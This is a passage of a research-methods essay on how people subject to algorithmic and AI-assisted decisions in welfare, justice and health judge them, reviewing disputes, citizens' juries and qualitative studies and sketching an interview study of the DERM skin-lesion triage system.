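Some of the strongest objections to AI in government have come from people harmed by systems already in use. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered families to repay childcare benefits. Its algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. An audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019, a parliamentary inquiry followed, and the government resigned in 2021. Australia's Robodebt scheme greatly overstated how much people owed the state and, as Szafran and Bach note, caused severe psychological distress.

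These families could have objected to the algorithm, to the accusation, or to having nobody who would answer them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the Dutch case, one of 43 disputes over AI that it analyses. It reports that challengers criticised both the design of the algorithm and the conduct of the authority, including its exclusion of affected people from decisions. The authority defended the algorithm and avoided scrutiny. A family would have experienced the accusation and the lack of answers directly, but would have had little chance of discovering on its own that nationality counted against it.

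Pi and colleagues group 15 disputes under bias and allocation, ranging from welfare to school grades. People challenged the system's design in 11 of them, the institution's practices in 11, and particular outputs in six. These counts suggest that public disputes are mostly about how a system works and how the institution behaves, even when they start with one bad decision. In eight of the 15 disputes, the organisation responded by avoiding scrutiny.

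Lawyers and campaigners help to shape public demands, however, so these differ from private grievances. In Idaho, people receiving disability and health support through Medicaid sued over a formula that set their budgets. The state claimed the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that they had no meaningful opportunity to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required a new tool and better appeals. In March 2025, a court held the state in contempt for its delays. Perhaps losing support hurt the plaintiffs most, but the lack of an explanation was the complaint a court could act on.

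In a similar case in Arkansas, officials and recipients disagreed sharply about what makes a decision fair. In 2016, a new scoring tool greatly reduced home care hours for nearly half of recipients. Officials called the tool "much more objective" than human assessors, whom they considered prone to favouritism. Some Germans gave the same reason for calling automated decisions fair. The tool was objective in that it applied one rule to everyone, but this was little help to people whose conditions the rule did not properly take into account.

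Several organisations have used human involvement as a defence. UnitedHealth, an American insurer facing a lawsuit over refused medical cover, maintains that its algorithm only advises the people who decide. In Detroit, police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after a false facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". Frontline staff sometimes deserve the blame, but Pi and colleagues connect such cases with what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which these staff take the blame for a system they barely control.

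Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, made a related argument when applicants sued it for discrimination. It said that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected this as a complete defence, and the case continues. The patients in the German focus groups wanted a human to decide so that somebody would be responsible, but in these disputes, dividing the decision between humans and AI let each organisation say that someone else was responsible.

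Pi and colleagues worked from news reports, official statements and legal documents, and did not interview the people affected. They also selected disputes that had attracted attention, so their study misses people who gave up or never learned about the AI. Their analysis therefore cannot show whether Dutch parents minded the algorithm more than the accusation. Finding out would require asking the parents themselves, preferably including families who never went to court or spoke to a journalist.

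### Former prisoners, defendants and claimants

People who have been through the justice system may worry less about AI than about the humans who judge them. Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, mailed ten open-ended questions to people who had experienced parole, and 31 replied. One of the researchers had spent more than 25 years in California prisons.

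The former prisoners described parole commissioners who held cultural stereotypes about how a reformed person should speak and behave, and who saw applicants as manipulative or unreformed depending on how they compared with the stereotype. The judges in the 2020 survey argued that only humans can weigh the personal side of a case, but these former prisoners thought the commissioners had weighed it badly.

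They imagined tools that would document what they had achieved in prison, explain the board's psychological concepts in culturally familiar terms, and reduce the work that fell on their families, but they did not ask for a machine to replace the board. Jobseekers seem to think similarly. Szafran and Bach cite research by Scott and colleagues (2022) in which jobseekers valued practical help from algorithmic tools and imagined uses well beyond predictions about themselves.

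Savage and colleagues asked what technology could do for people preparing for parole, so their results do not show what prisoners think of risk scores. They write that earlier research has paid comparatively little attention to prisoners' own ideas about technology. No study discussed here interviewed defendants about a score in their own case or asked benefit claimants about an AI-assisted decision on their own claim.

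Interviewing defendants about their scores would be difficult, because many may not know that a score exists. In Pennsylvania, even the judge sees only a text box, not the score. An interviewer who had to tell defendants about the score would record only their first reaction.

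## Citizens' juries and the judgements people reach after discussion

The organisers of a citizens' jury inform people about an issue and ask for their judgement days later, to get beyond first reactions. A small, demographically mixed group hears expert witnesses, questions them, discusses a policy question and then votes or writes recommendations. Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center, an American organisation, devised the method in 1971.

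A survey estimates what people think now, even if they have never considered the matter. According to Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, a jury's verdict is supposed to represent what the wider public would recommend if it had the same chance to learn and deliberate. Jurors also have to defend their views to people who disagree.

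A survey is the better guide to how patients will react to a result from DERM, because they will not have spent a week with expert witnesses. A jury is more useful for finding out which rule people would accept once they know its drawbacks. In one survey of 170 physicians, 88% preferred AI that provides explanations, but their choice did not involve giving up any accuracy.

### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

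In February 2019, two British citizens' juries considered how to trade off accuracy and explainability in AI decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days, one in Coventry and the other in Manchester, with the same programme and facilitators.

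In ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), jurors heard Sonia Olhede describe the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and Rhiannon Webster explain the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield for putting explanations first. On the third and fourth days, jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution.

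For each use, they chose between three imaginary systems. With a full explanation, anyone could trace the system's reasoning from start to end. With a partial one, people would know which factors mattered but not how. The 36 jurors voted anonymously, after discussion:

| System | Stroke | Kidney | Job applicants | Offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
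| 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In both medical cases, a large majority chose the most accurate system. In the other two, about three quarters gave up at least ten percentage points of accuracy to get some explanation.

The organisers took no vote on these questions before the juries began, so the results cannot show how many people changed their minds. They did ask applicants how comfortable they were with more decisions becoming fully automated as systems improve. Of the 36 jurors, 23 were not very or not at all comfortable. Most jurors later chose an opaque system for stroke and kidney patients, but this does not show that they had become more comfortable with automation. All three systems on the ballot were automated, so a juror who would have preferred a doctor could still have voted for the most accurate system.

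The two juries agreed closely except on recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. Jurors talk before they vote, and one persuasive speaker can change several jurors' minds, so 18 votes carry less information than 18 separate survey answers.

### Why explanations mattered more outside medicine

In the medical cases, jurors wanted a fast, correct answer and thought explanations could come later. Some added that an explanation would help little because patients could not change the medical facts behind the decision. One said of the kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors also compared the AI with current practice, in which they believed doctors seldom explain how they diagnosed a stroke. Only one juror thought AI should provide an explanation where a human normally would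 not.

The jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that there was a single best person for a job. A rejected applicant could use feedback to do better next time. For offenders, an explanation could expose bias, provide grounds for a challenge and show what to work on. Some jurors also expected it to start a conversation with the police in which remorse would count. This is close to what procedural justice researchers call voice. One juror said accuracy mattered less "because the data [are] so subjective anyway". If police records are biased, a system can score 95% for accuracy by reproducing the bias.

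Jurors were not unanimous about any of this. In the stroke case, some worried that doctors would rely too much on an unexplained result, or asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake. In the offender case, one favoured the opaque system because it would remove the bias of individual officers.

The contrast between medicine and other fields may partly reflect whether the person is helped or refused. The lottery remark describes a patient who gets the kidney. A patient who is passed over is in much the same position as a rejected job applicant and may well want to know why. The ICO acknowledges that its questions may have led jurors to think of the majority who receive a correct decision instead of the minority who don't. The choice of witnesses may have added to this effect. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supports people after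 strokes. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but from no rejected applicant or offender. A future jury could separate the effect of the field from that of the outcome by considering a medical case in which treatment is refused and a criminal justice case in which release is granted.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different fields instead of giving everyone a right to an explanation. The juries' votes support varying the rules, but they are weak grounds for withholding explanations from patients. Explanations matter most to people who receive a wrong decision, and the juries were not asked to consider the question from those people's point of view.

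The choice was also somewhat artificial. The organisers picked the accuracy figures to make the options distinct, and in some medical problems a simple, explainable model is about as accurate as a complex one. The ICO later discussed the results with people who build, buy or oversee AI. Some thought that organisations blamed technical limits for a lack of explanations when the real obstacle was cost. Jurors who gave up 20 points of accuracy for a full explanation clearly cared about having one, but the organisers did not find out how anyone would vote if the difference were only two points.

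### More recent juries

Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, asked a citizens' jury under what circumstances, if any, Australia should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Thirty jurors spent 15 days learning and talking online in March 2023, and 28 then met in Sydney for three days. They wrote 15 recommendations, each needing support from at least 24 jurors. The most fundamental was a national charter for health care AI, with an independent body to oversee it. The jurors asserted a right of access to AI and did not want it banned.

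In the discussion, one juror also opposed requiring AI to be trained on data from a mixture of groups, because they thought specialised data might serve minority patients better. A survey would probably not have captured this reasoning, and the answer alone could look like indifference to fairness.

Unlike the British organisers, the Australian ones measured jurors' views before and after the jury. The share who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, although this does not show how much they actually knew. Support for AI also increased, but there was no comparison group, so the increase could reflect the evidence, the particular speakers or a wish to please the hosts.

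In Ireland, 24 jurors considered AI in health care from September to December 2024. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes how they voted on a scale of "Love it, Like it, Live with it, Lament it, Loathe it". A recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three. A proposal could therefore pass because few jurors strongly opposed it, so the 25 that passed, including human oversight and a national strategy, were not necessarily anyone's favourites. Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ, reported that the jury also wanted an independent regulator and commissioner.

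Citizens' juries on AI in the courts are harder to find. The RSA, a British charity, held a four-day jury on automated decisions in 2018, and the 2019 juries considered the offender case, but both came before judges had chatbots. Judges in England and Wales can now use Microsoft Copilot. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that the justice system is adopting AI faster than independent researchers can produce evidence about how AI affects the people the system serves. The ICO commissioned another jury, which met online in March 2026, but its 20 members discussed data from devices that read or stimulate the brain, according to The Living Library.

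### Changing a skin cancer system during its design

Public discussion can also influence a system before anyone uses it. In Augsburg, Germany, the OCTOLAB project is developing AI that analyses scans of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, and helps doctors set the laser that treats it. *Enhancing trust and agency* (Ziethmann, Stieler and colleagues, 2026) reports what 13 residents thought of the system. The single focus group lasted about two hours and had no opposing witnesses or vote, but participants were introduced to AI and the prototype before discussing its use by doctors, by nurses and by people at home.

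Some participants were not troubled by AI that cannot provide explanations, and one said that "every person is a black box". They wanted to know when a doctor was using AI and what data it had been trained on, and to be able to refuse it without getting worse care. One participant asked whether the doctor or the AI would assess the patient first, fearing, like many of Schaffernak and colleagues' participants, that the AI's diagnosis would sway the doctor. The group was more willing to accept AI advice on diagnosis than on treatment.

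The project team responded by covering automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically, in doctors' training. It also decided to show confidence scores and heatmaps, which mark the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI. Heatmaps probably do not give these participants what they asked for, because the participants were more interested in honest communication from doctors than in technical detail. Ziethmann and colleagues note that such displays can distort doctors' reasoning as well as support it. The team has not yet decided how to respond to the scepticism about treatment advice, which the system is designed to give.

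All 13 participants were white and had volunteered after seeing posters or flyers. The researchers did not look for patients with the disease, and did not go back to ask whether the changes satisfied anyone.

### Witnesses and framing

Whoever chooses the witnesses can steer a jury, even without meaning to. In *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022) examine this problem in their own one-day jury of 12 people. Two of the researchers were the only expert witnesses, and the third was the facilitator. They argue that their backgrounds and ways of speaking influenced the jurors' conclusions, but that any other experts would have influenced them too.

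The British organisers took more precautions. An independent panel of three checked the materials for bias, each side had its own advocate, and the people who designed the juries did not analyse the discussions. These measures protect jurors from a one-sided case but do less to address a question that assumes a trade-off. Holding the same jury twice was a good way to test whether the result would repeat, but both groups heard the same witnesses. To measure the witnesses' influence, organisers would have to randomly assign different witnesses to several juries, which would be expensive.

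The four expert speakers at the Australian jury were also co-authors of its published results. They reviewed one another's presentations, and jurors could question them and ask for more information. But Frost and colleagues found that the organisers had neither told jurors who chose the evidence nor published those people's conflicts of interest. Three of the four evaluators had helped to run the jury, so their criticisms are more convincing than their praise. The evaluators also report that nearly a third of the jurors felt short of time, although each juror worked for at least 24 hours.

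### Who the jurors stand for

Thirty people are too few to estimate national opinion reliably. Carter and colleagues reply that a jury has a political purpose, which is to give everyone an equal chance of being invited and to bring together people from different backgrounds. They add that people in much larger groups may contribute less because they expect others to speak for them.

This is a good defence of using small juries to develop proposals and reasons. It is less convincing as a defence of vote counts, because jurors' votes show what an informed public would decide only if the jurors resemble the public. In Australia, the organisers invited 6,000 randomly chosen households and received 109 eligible replies (1.8%). They could match the jury to the population on age or education, but not on willingness to spend 18 days discussing AI.

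The Jefferson Center, which helped to run the British juries, lists their recruitment as "random selection", but 32 of the 36 jurors came through advertisements on a job website. Many were presumably looking for work, which may have made them unusually sympathetic to a rejected applicant who wants feedback.

### What sponsors do with the verdict

A government can praise a citizens' jury without acting on its recommendations. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) describes juries as a "relatively marginal practice" and calls for more evidence that they affect policy. The Irish jurors sent ministers an open letter on February 21, 2025, and the government had not responded by the end of that month.

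Some sponsors do use the results. The 2019 juries informed the guidance that the ICO had to write on explaining AI decisions. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that an advisory board used other juries' findings to recommend changes to how a national patient record service communicates with the public. Better communication is a modest concession, however, because a sponsor can make it without changing what it does with the data.

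A jury is probably more likely to have an effect if the officials responsible for a policy help set the question and commit in advance to responding to the verdict. Frost and colleagues regret not involving more of these officials in Australia, but also recognise that officials who help write the question may frame it to suit themselves.

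## What a qualitative study should measure

Qualitative researchers study what people mean by their choices, which a vote in a citizens' jury doesn't show. They establish which judgements and reasons exist among the people they talk to and how these connect, but not how common they are. This is still measurement, because the researcher can get it wrong. For example, a researcher who reports that a patient accepted a result because she trusted her doctor is wrong if the patient accepted it because she saw no way to object.

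*Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight online discussions held with 47 Australians in June 2022. Participants rated their support for AI in health care on a five-point scale, and a moderator asked why they had picked, for example, "somewhat support" over "strongly support". People who chose "somewhat" often meant that their support depended on certain conditions, such as what the AI would do and whether their data would be safe. A pollster who read "somewhat" as mild enthusiasm would misunderstand them. The study shows what the answer can mean, but it cannot show how many Australians think this way, because 89% of the participants had a degree.

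### Ten things to find out

An interviewer should start by asking what the person believes the AI did. A fairness rating means little if a patient thinks the AI made the diagnosis when it only sorted the queue. The word "AI" can influence the answers. One interviewee in *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* objected to it, asking, "Do you want something artificial or do you want something real?" So it is better to begin with a question that leaves the word out, such as "Can you take me through how they reached this result, as far as you know?"

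People also judge an AI-assisted decision against some alternative, and researchers rarely ask which one. The meta-analyses found that people prefer human experts to AI but have no preference between AI and non-experts. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers, included a questionnaire item on whether a tool's recommended driving times were as good as those of "an experienced driver". Specifying the alternative makes answers comparable, but a new driver may never have made that comparison. An interviewer can let people name their own alternative by asking, "If there had been no computer involved, who would have decided, and how do you think it would have gone?"

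Feeling heard is different from feeling individually considered. A defendant can speak at length to a judge who then applies a standard rule, while a dermatologist can study a patient's photograph closely without meeting them. A two-part question can cover both: "Was there anything about you that they should have known? Did you get to say it, and did it make a difference?" As Metikoš and van Domselaar explain in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025), a chance to contest a decision can matter for a person's dignity even when it doesn't change the outcome.

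Responsibility is a common concern. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a study of AI in prostate cancer diagnosis, 105 of 128 patients said it was important or very important to know who has ultimate responsibility. But "Who is responsible?" is a poor interview question, because it could mean who caused a mistake, who should explain it or who should pay for it. A more concrete version is "Suppose this turns out to be wrong. Who would you go to first, and who should answer for it?" A patient may say they would go to their family doctor first but that the hospital should answer for the mistake, even though the family doctor had no part in the decision.

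The outcome can affect everything else a person says about a decision. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* cites two studies in which people tended to consider an algorithm fairer when it benefited them, though in one of them the effect appeared only among people with less education. In a third study, people found an algorithm more unfair the further the result was from what they had expected. Researchers who begin interviewing after people learn the result cannot easily separate these influences, so they need to ask beforehand, "What result do you expect, and what do you think of how the decision is being made?"

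Participants in the court experiments may have rated brief reviews highly because they imagined a serious check. An interviewer can ask, "You said a doctor checked it. What do you picture the doctor doing?" What the reviewer does also matters for contesting a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that a decision is harder to contest when a human has the final say, because the person contesting it needs to understand how the human used the AI's recommendation.

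Acceptance can be agreement, indifference or resignation. A heart patient in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* wanted to hear whether the result was good or bad and was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved". This remark could express any of the three. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes people who think a decision was correct but want a different one in future from people who think it was wrong and want it overturned. Neither group includes people who think the decision was wrong but do nothing. To find them, an interviewer can ask, "If you had disagreed, what could you have done about it?" Someone who describes a realistic way to object but chose not to use it is more likely to agree with the decision than someone who cannot think of one.

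Researchers know little about what people do after a decision. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* found few studies of the consequences, and these mostly asked about intentions. In a study of university admissions, students who considered the procedure unfair were more willing to leave the university, but their view of the outcome made no such difference. Interviewers should ask about events rather than intentions: "What was the first thing you did after you got the result? And since then?" They should also ask what the person knew at the time, because someone who never appealed may not have had enough information to start a review. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes this from having enough information to overturn the decision.

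Asking people what would change their minds helps show what their views depend on. In the prostate cancer study, 57 of 130 patients would be comfortable with clinically approved AI without knowing more about it, 66 wanted access to more information, and five would not want AI no matter what they learned. An interviewer could ask "What could somebody have told you, or done, that would have made you see this differently?" If the answer is "an explanation", it helps to ask whether the person wants to know how the system works in general or why it produced this particular result. Explanations do not always help. In one study, people saw an algorithm as less fair when an explanation made them realize that it had divided resources unevenly.

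Finally, a study should measure how people's views change over time. *On the Way to Improving Experimental Protocols to Evaluate Users' Trust* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions and found that most studies involved a single interaction of under 20 minutes. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) argues that clinicians start forming trust before they see a system, partly through colleagues and the system's developers. Patients probably form views in a similar way, such as when a friend receives a wrong diagnosis or a hospital appears in the news. In a later interview, the researcher can ask "Has anything happened since we last spoke that changed how you think about this?" before reminding the person of their earlier answers.

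### Where the targets come from and which methods suit them

Researchers have recommended some of these targets in print. Others are inferences from weaknesses in existing studies, so they have less support.

| What to find out | Basis | Most suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did, in the person's view | Recommended in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* | Interview |
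| Which human decision they compare it with | Inferred | Interview |
| Whether they felt heard and considered | Partly inferred, partly from theory in Metikoš and van Domselaar | Interview, observation of hearings |
| Whom they hold responsible | Recommended in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* | Interview, focus group |
| How the outcome affected the judgement | Inferred | Interviews or written answers before and after the result |
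| Whether human review seemed real | Inferred, though *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls for closer study of hybrid decisions | Interview, observation, think-aloud |
| Whether acceptance is agreement or resignation | Inferred | Interview |
| What they did next | Recommended in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* | Diary, interview, official records |
| What would change their mind | Partly inferred; *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* recommends experiments on acceptable trade-offs | Focus group, interview |
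| How the view changes over time | Recommended by Vereschak and colleagues for clinicians | Diary, repeated interviews |

Interviews suit most of the targets because the researcher can follow up on an unclear answer. Their main weakness is that they rely on participants' memories. Vereschak and colleagues recommend the critical incident technique, in which the interviewer asks about a particular event that strengthened or damaged trust and what other people did at the time. Questions about a specific event are harder to answer with a vague opinion than questions about AI in medicine generally.

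In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they do something, so the researcher doesn't have to rely on their memory. Vereschak and colleagues found that researchers seldom use this method. Decision subjects rarely watch the decision being made, but they can think aloud as they open the letter that announces it. Doctors can think aloud while checking the AI's label, although talking may make them look more carefully than usual.

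Observation shows whether a review takes place and how long it lasts, which may differ from what the system's designers intended. In a survey cited by Browne and colleagues, 82% of radiologists who used BoneXpert, a program built to automate the rating of bone age from X-rays, still assessed the images themselves to some degree. But observation cannot show whether a doctor who follows the AI trusts it. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers watched meetings at a child welfare agency, noted when staff seemed frustrated with an algorithm or appreciated it, and brought up those moments in 20 interviews. This let staff explain behaviour that the researchers might otherwise have misread.

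Focus groups can show which reasons people still hold after hearing objections. Frost and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to change their rating after hearing the others. Both supporters and opponents of AI tended to move towards "somewhat support". They may have been persuaded or may have wanted to fit in. Because of the pressure to fit in, a focus group is a poor place to ask whether someone felt powerless, so researchers should hold individual interviews first.

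### A worked design for skin-lesion triage

DERM is a system that labels photographs of skin lesions in English hospitals. In *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, Jones, Calanzani and colleagues (2025) note that few qualitative studies examine views of AI for detecting skin cancer. In *Patient perspectives of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Kawsar, Hussain and colleagues (2023) studied patients on a real skin cancer pathway, but the team included Skin Analytics, which makes DERM. A new study of how patients judge DERM should use interviewers who work for neither the company nor the hospital, and who tell patients so.

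The study would interview 40 patients in five groups:

| Group | DERM's label | What happened next | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Benign | A second reader agreed, and the hospital discharged the patient | 8 |
| B | Benign | A second reader disagreed and kept the patient on the urgent pathway | 8 |
| C | Suspicious | A dermatologist ordered a biopsy, which found no cancer | 8 |
| D | Suspicious | A dermatologist ordered a biopsy, which found cancer | 8 |
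| E | Benign | The hospital discharged the patient without a second read | 8 |

Groups A to D received AI-assisted decisions, and group E received a fully automated one. The outcome was favourable for A and E and unfavourable for D. Patients in B had to wait longer, and those in C had a fright and a biopsy that turned out to be unnecessary. Patients in A and E had the same label and the same result, so comparing them helps show what a clinician's check means to patients. Group B shows how patients react when a human overrules the AI, as second readers of DERM's labels often do.

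Each group should include people with and without a history of skin cancer. *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Telemedicine in Dermatology* describes a study of AI screening in which 32 of the 48 participants had such a history, and recommends analysing the two kinds of patient separately in future research. At least ten of the patients in groups A to D should have black or brown skin. Group E would have none if hospitals follow NICE's advice to keep the second read for these patients. Researchers should therefore compare E only with the lighter-skinned patients in A. Otherwise, they could mistake a difference in experience of health care for an effect of the second read.

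To learn how the outcome affects patients' judgements, the researchers have to reach patients before the result. This is difficult because only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer:

patients needed for 8 cancers = 8 / 0.06 ≈ 133

To allow for dropouts, the researchers would need to recruit about 200 patients at the photograph appointment. Interviewing all of them would be expensive, so each would answer three questions in writing: what will happen to the photographs, what result they expect, and what they think of the process so far. The researchers would choose 40 people for interviews once the results were known.

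The main interview would last about an hour and take place within two weeks of the final result. For the next three months, patients would record a short voice message whenever they worried about the lesion, asked someone for advice or discussed the result. A half-hour interview would follow at six months. With permission, the researchers would check medical records for return visits, second opinions and complaints. Finally, two focus groups of six patients would discuss whether hospitals should drop the second read.

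The researchers would also observe 12 second-read sessions and interview ten of the clinicians doing them. For comparison, the plan for the NHS evaluation of AI for chest scans, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, included interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with up to 18 patients and carers, and observation of up to 30 meetings. Observing meetings helps researchers learn how a hospital introduces AI, but they can see how carefully clinicians check the label only by watching them read the images.

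The main interview would open with "Tell me what happened after your doctor referred you." The interviewer would not mention AI until the patient did or the story reached the result. The interviewer would next ask how the patient pictures the check, who would otherwise have looked at the lesion, and whether anyone missed something important. Then they would ask what the patient did afterwards, what else the patient could have done, and whom the patient would call if the lesion changed. At the end, the interviewer would explain how the hospital had actually reached the result. The researchers would analyse the patient's reaction separately, because the explanation is new information.

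Interviewing patients could change how often they return to the doctor, which the study is trying to measure. A patient who talks about a mole for an hour may worry about it more and go back. An interviewer who hears that a lesion is growing must tell the patient to seek help, even though this affects the data on return visits. The researchers could roughly gauge the effect of the interviews by comparing these patients' records with those of patients who answered only the written questions.

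### Coding one answer

Coding means attaching short labels to passages of a transcript so that researchers can compare them. The following excerpt is invented. The speaker is an imaginary patient in group A, whom the hospital discharged after a second read:

> They said the computer had passed it and then a doctor had a look. Maybe he did. It came back the same afternoon, so how long can he have spent on it? But what was I going to do, argue? My own doctor sent me because she didn't like the edges, and she's been looking at my back for twenty years. I did ring her, after a week. If somebody had just told me what they saw, I'd have left it alone.

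A researcher might code it like this:

| Words in the invented excerpt | Code | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| "the computer had passed it and then a doctor had a look" | AI first, doctor second | What the AI did, in the patient's view |
| "how long can he have spent on it?" | Speed as a sign of a shallow check | Whether human review seemed real |
| "what was I going to do, argue?" | No way to object | Agreement or resignation |
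| "she's been looking at my back for twenty years" | Family doctor who knows the patient | The human comparison |
| "I did ring her, after a week" | Sought further advice | What the patient did next |
| "If somebody had just told me what they saw" | Wants a specific reason | What would change the patient's mind |

The connections between the codes are more informative than the codes themselves. This patient doubts the check because the result came quickly, although patients in the real DERM evaluation liked speed most. The patient compares the hospital's unseen doctor with a family doctor, not with a dermatologist. The hospital's records would show a discharge without a complaint, which a manager could take for satisfaction.

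"What was I going to do, argue?" may express resignation, or it may be a joking way to say that doctors know best. The patient may have phoned because the lesion itched rather than because they doubted the check. A good interviewer would have asked about both the remark and the call, and a good analyst would mark the code as uncertain if the interviewer had not.

### How many interviews are enough

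Researchers often stop interviewing at "saturation", when further interviews add little new. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five health studies with 30 to 70 interviews each. In all five, 90% of the codes had appeared after 15 to 23 interviews, but the last new code appeared in one of the final interviews. Studies with looser questions, codes developed from the data or less knowledgeable participants may need more interviews. All three conditions apply when patients talk freely about an AI they barely noticed.

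Other estimates depend on how similar the participants are. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* reports that one analysis reached saturation after 12 interviews with a fairly uniform group, while another needed 20 to 40 to find themes that held across several sites. The paper also describes a stopping rule in which researchers analyse an initial set of interviews, such as ten, and stop once three more in a row add nothing new. *Dialoguing with algorithms*, a study of older adults who use generative AI for health decisions, applied a similar rule and stopped after 16 interviews.

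The rule of three is weak protection against missing a minority view. If a share p of the population holds a view, and everyone who holds it mentions it, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people mentions it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one person in ten holds a view, the chance that three interviews in a row miss it is 0.9³, or 73%, so three interviews with nothing new are likely even when such a view remains undiscovered. The chance of hearing it at least once is 98.5% in 40 interviews but only 57% in a single group of eight. The design above could therefore find most of the views among these patients, but one could conclude little about a group from the absence of a rare view in its interviews.

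Real samples do worse than the formula predicts, because volunteers are not a random selection and people do not mention everything they think. Who takes part also matters more than the number of interviews. For example, forty interviews with satisfied patients would not reveal how it feels to have a needless biopsy.

### Agreement between coders or reflexive analysis

There are two main ways to analyse the transcripts, and they imply different standards of quality. In a codebook analysis, researchers define the codes early, and several people apply them independently. They then calculate how well they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

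κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 40 passages and each marks four as "resignation", with no overlap. They agree on the other 32, so their raw agreement is 80%. By chance, they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. Raw agreement is high even though the coders never agree that a passage shows resignation. Discussing disagreements can help. The two people who coded abstracts for *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* began with a kappa of 0.55 and reached 0.74 in a second test after discussing their differences.

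Braun and Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, reject this standard. In *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine* (2024), they argue that coding always involves interpretation, so researchers should examine how their assumptions influence it instead of trying to remove that influence. In this view, agreement between coders doesn't show that they are right, and saturation is not a suitable reason to stop interviewing. Frost and colleagues worked this way, with one researcher coding and a colleague who had helped run several of the discussions challenging her interpretations.

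Braun and Clarke also distinguish a theme from a summary of a topic. "Views on the second read" is a topic, which could include patients who have nothing in common. "A check I can't see doesn't count" would be a theme, because it states an idea that several patients share. Many health studies use reflexive analysis but report topics. Braun and Clarke reviewed 20 papers from one medical journal and found some mismatch between aims and methods in all of them. However, they judged the papers by the values of their own approach, and they acknowledge that other researchers think the approaches can be combined.

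In the skin-lesion study, the method of analysis should depend on what the researchers want to find out. A codebook suits questions such as whether a patient knew that AI was involved or phoned the family doctor, because two coders ought to agree on the answers and the researchers can check some of them against records. Reflexive analysis is more suitable for judging whether a patient was resigned, since that depends on tone and context. Braun and Clarke would object to mixing the two in one analysis, but the researchers can carry them out separately and explain which standard applies to each.

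### Looking for cases that do not fit

A negative case is one that contradicts the explanation the researchers are developing. Suppose they come to believe that patients doubt the second read when the result arrives quickly. They should then look for patients who got a quick result and had no doubts, and for patients who waited for weeks and still thought nobody had looked. If the patients with quick results and no doubts had all spoken to a nurse who described the check, the revised explanation would be that speed causes doubt only when nobody tells the patient what happened.

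This search is a reason to keep interviewing after most codes have appeared. In the studies that Squire and colleagues examined, 44% to 64% of the codes that first appeared after 90% of codes had been found applied to only one interview. They see diminishing returns in these late codes, which is reasonable for a study that aims to list the main concerns. But when a study aims to explain why people accept a decision, one interview that contradicts the explanation can be more informative than ten that fit it.

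### Checklists and confidence in the findings

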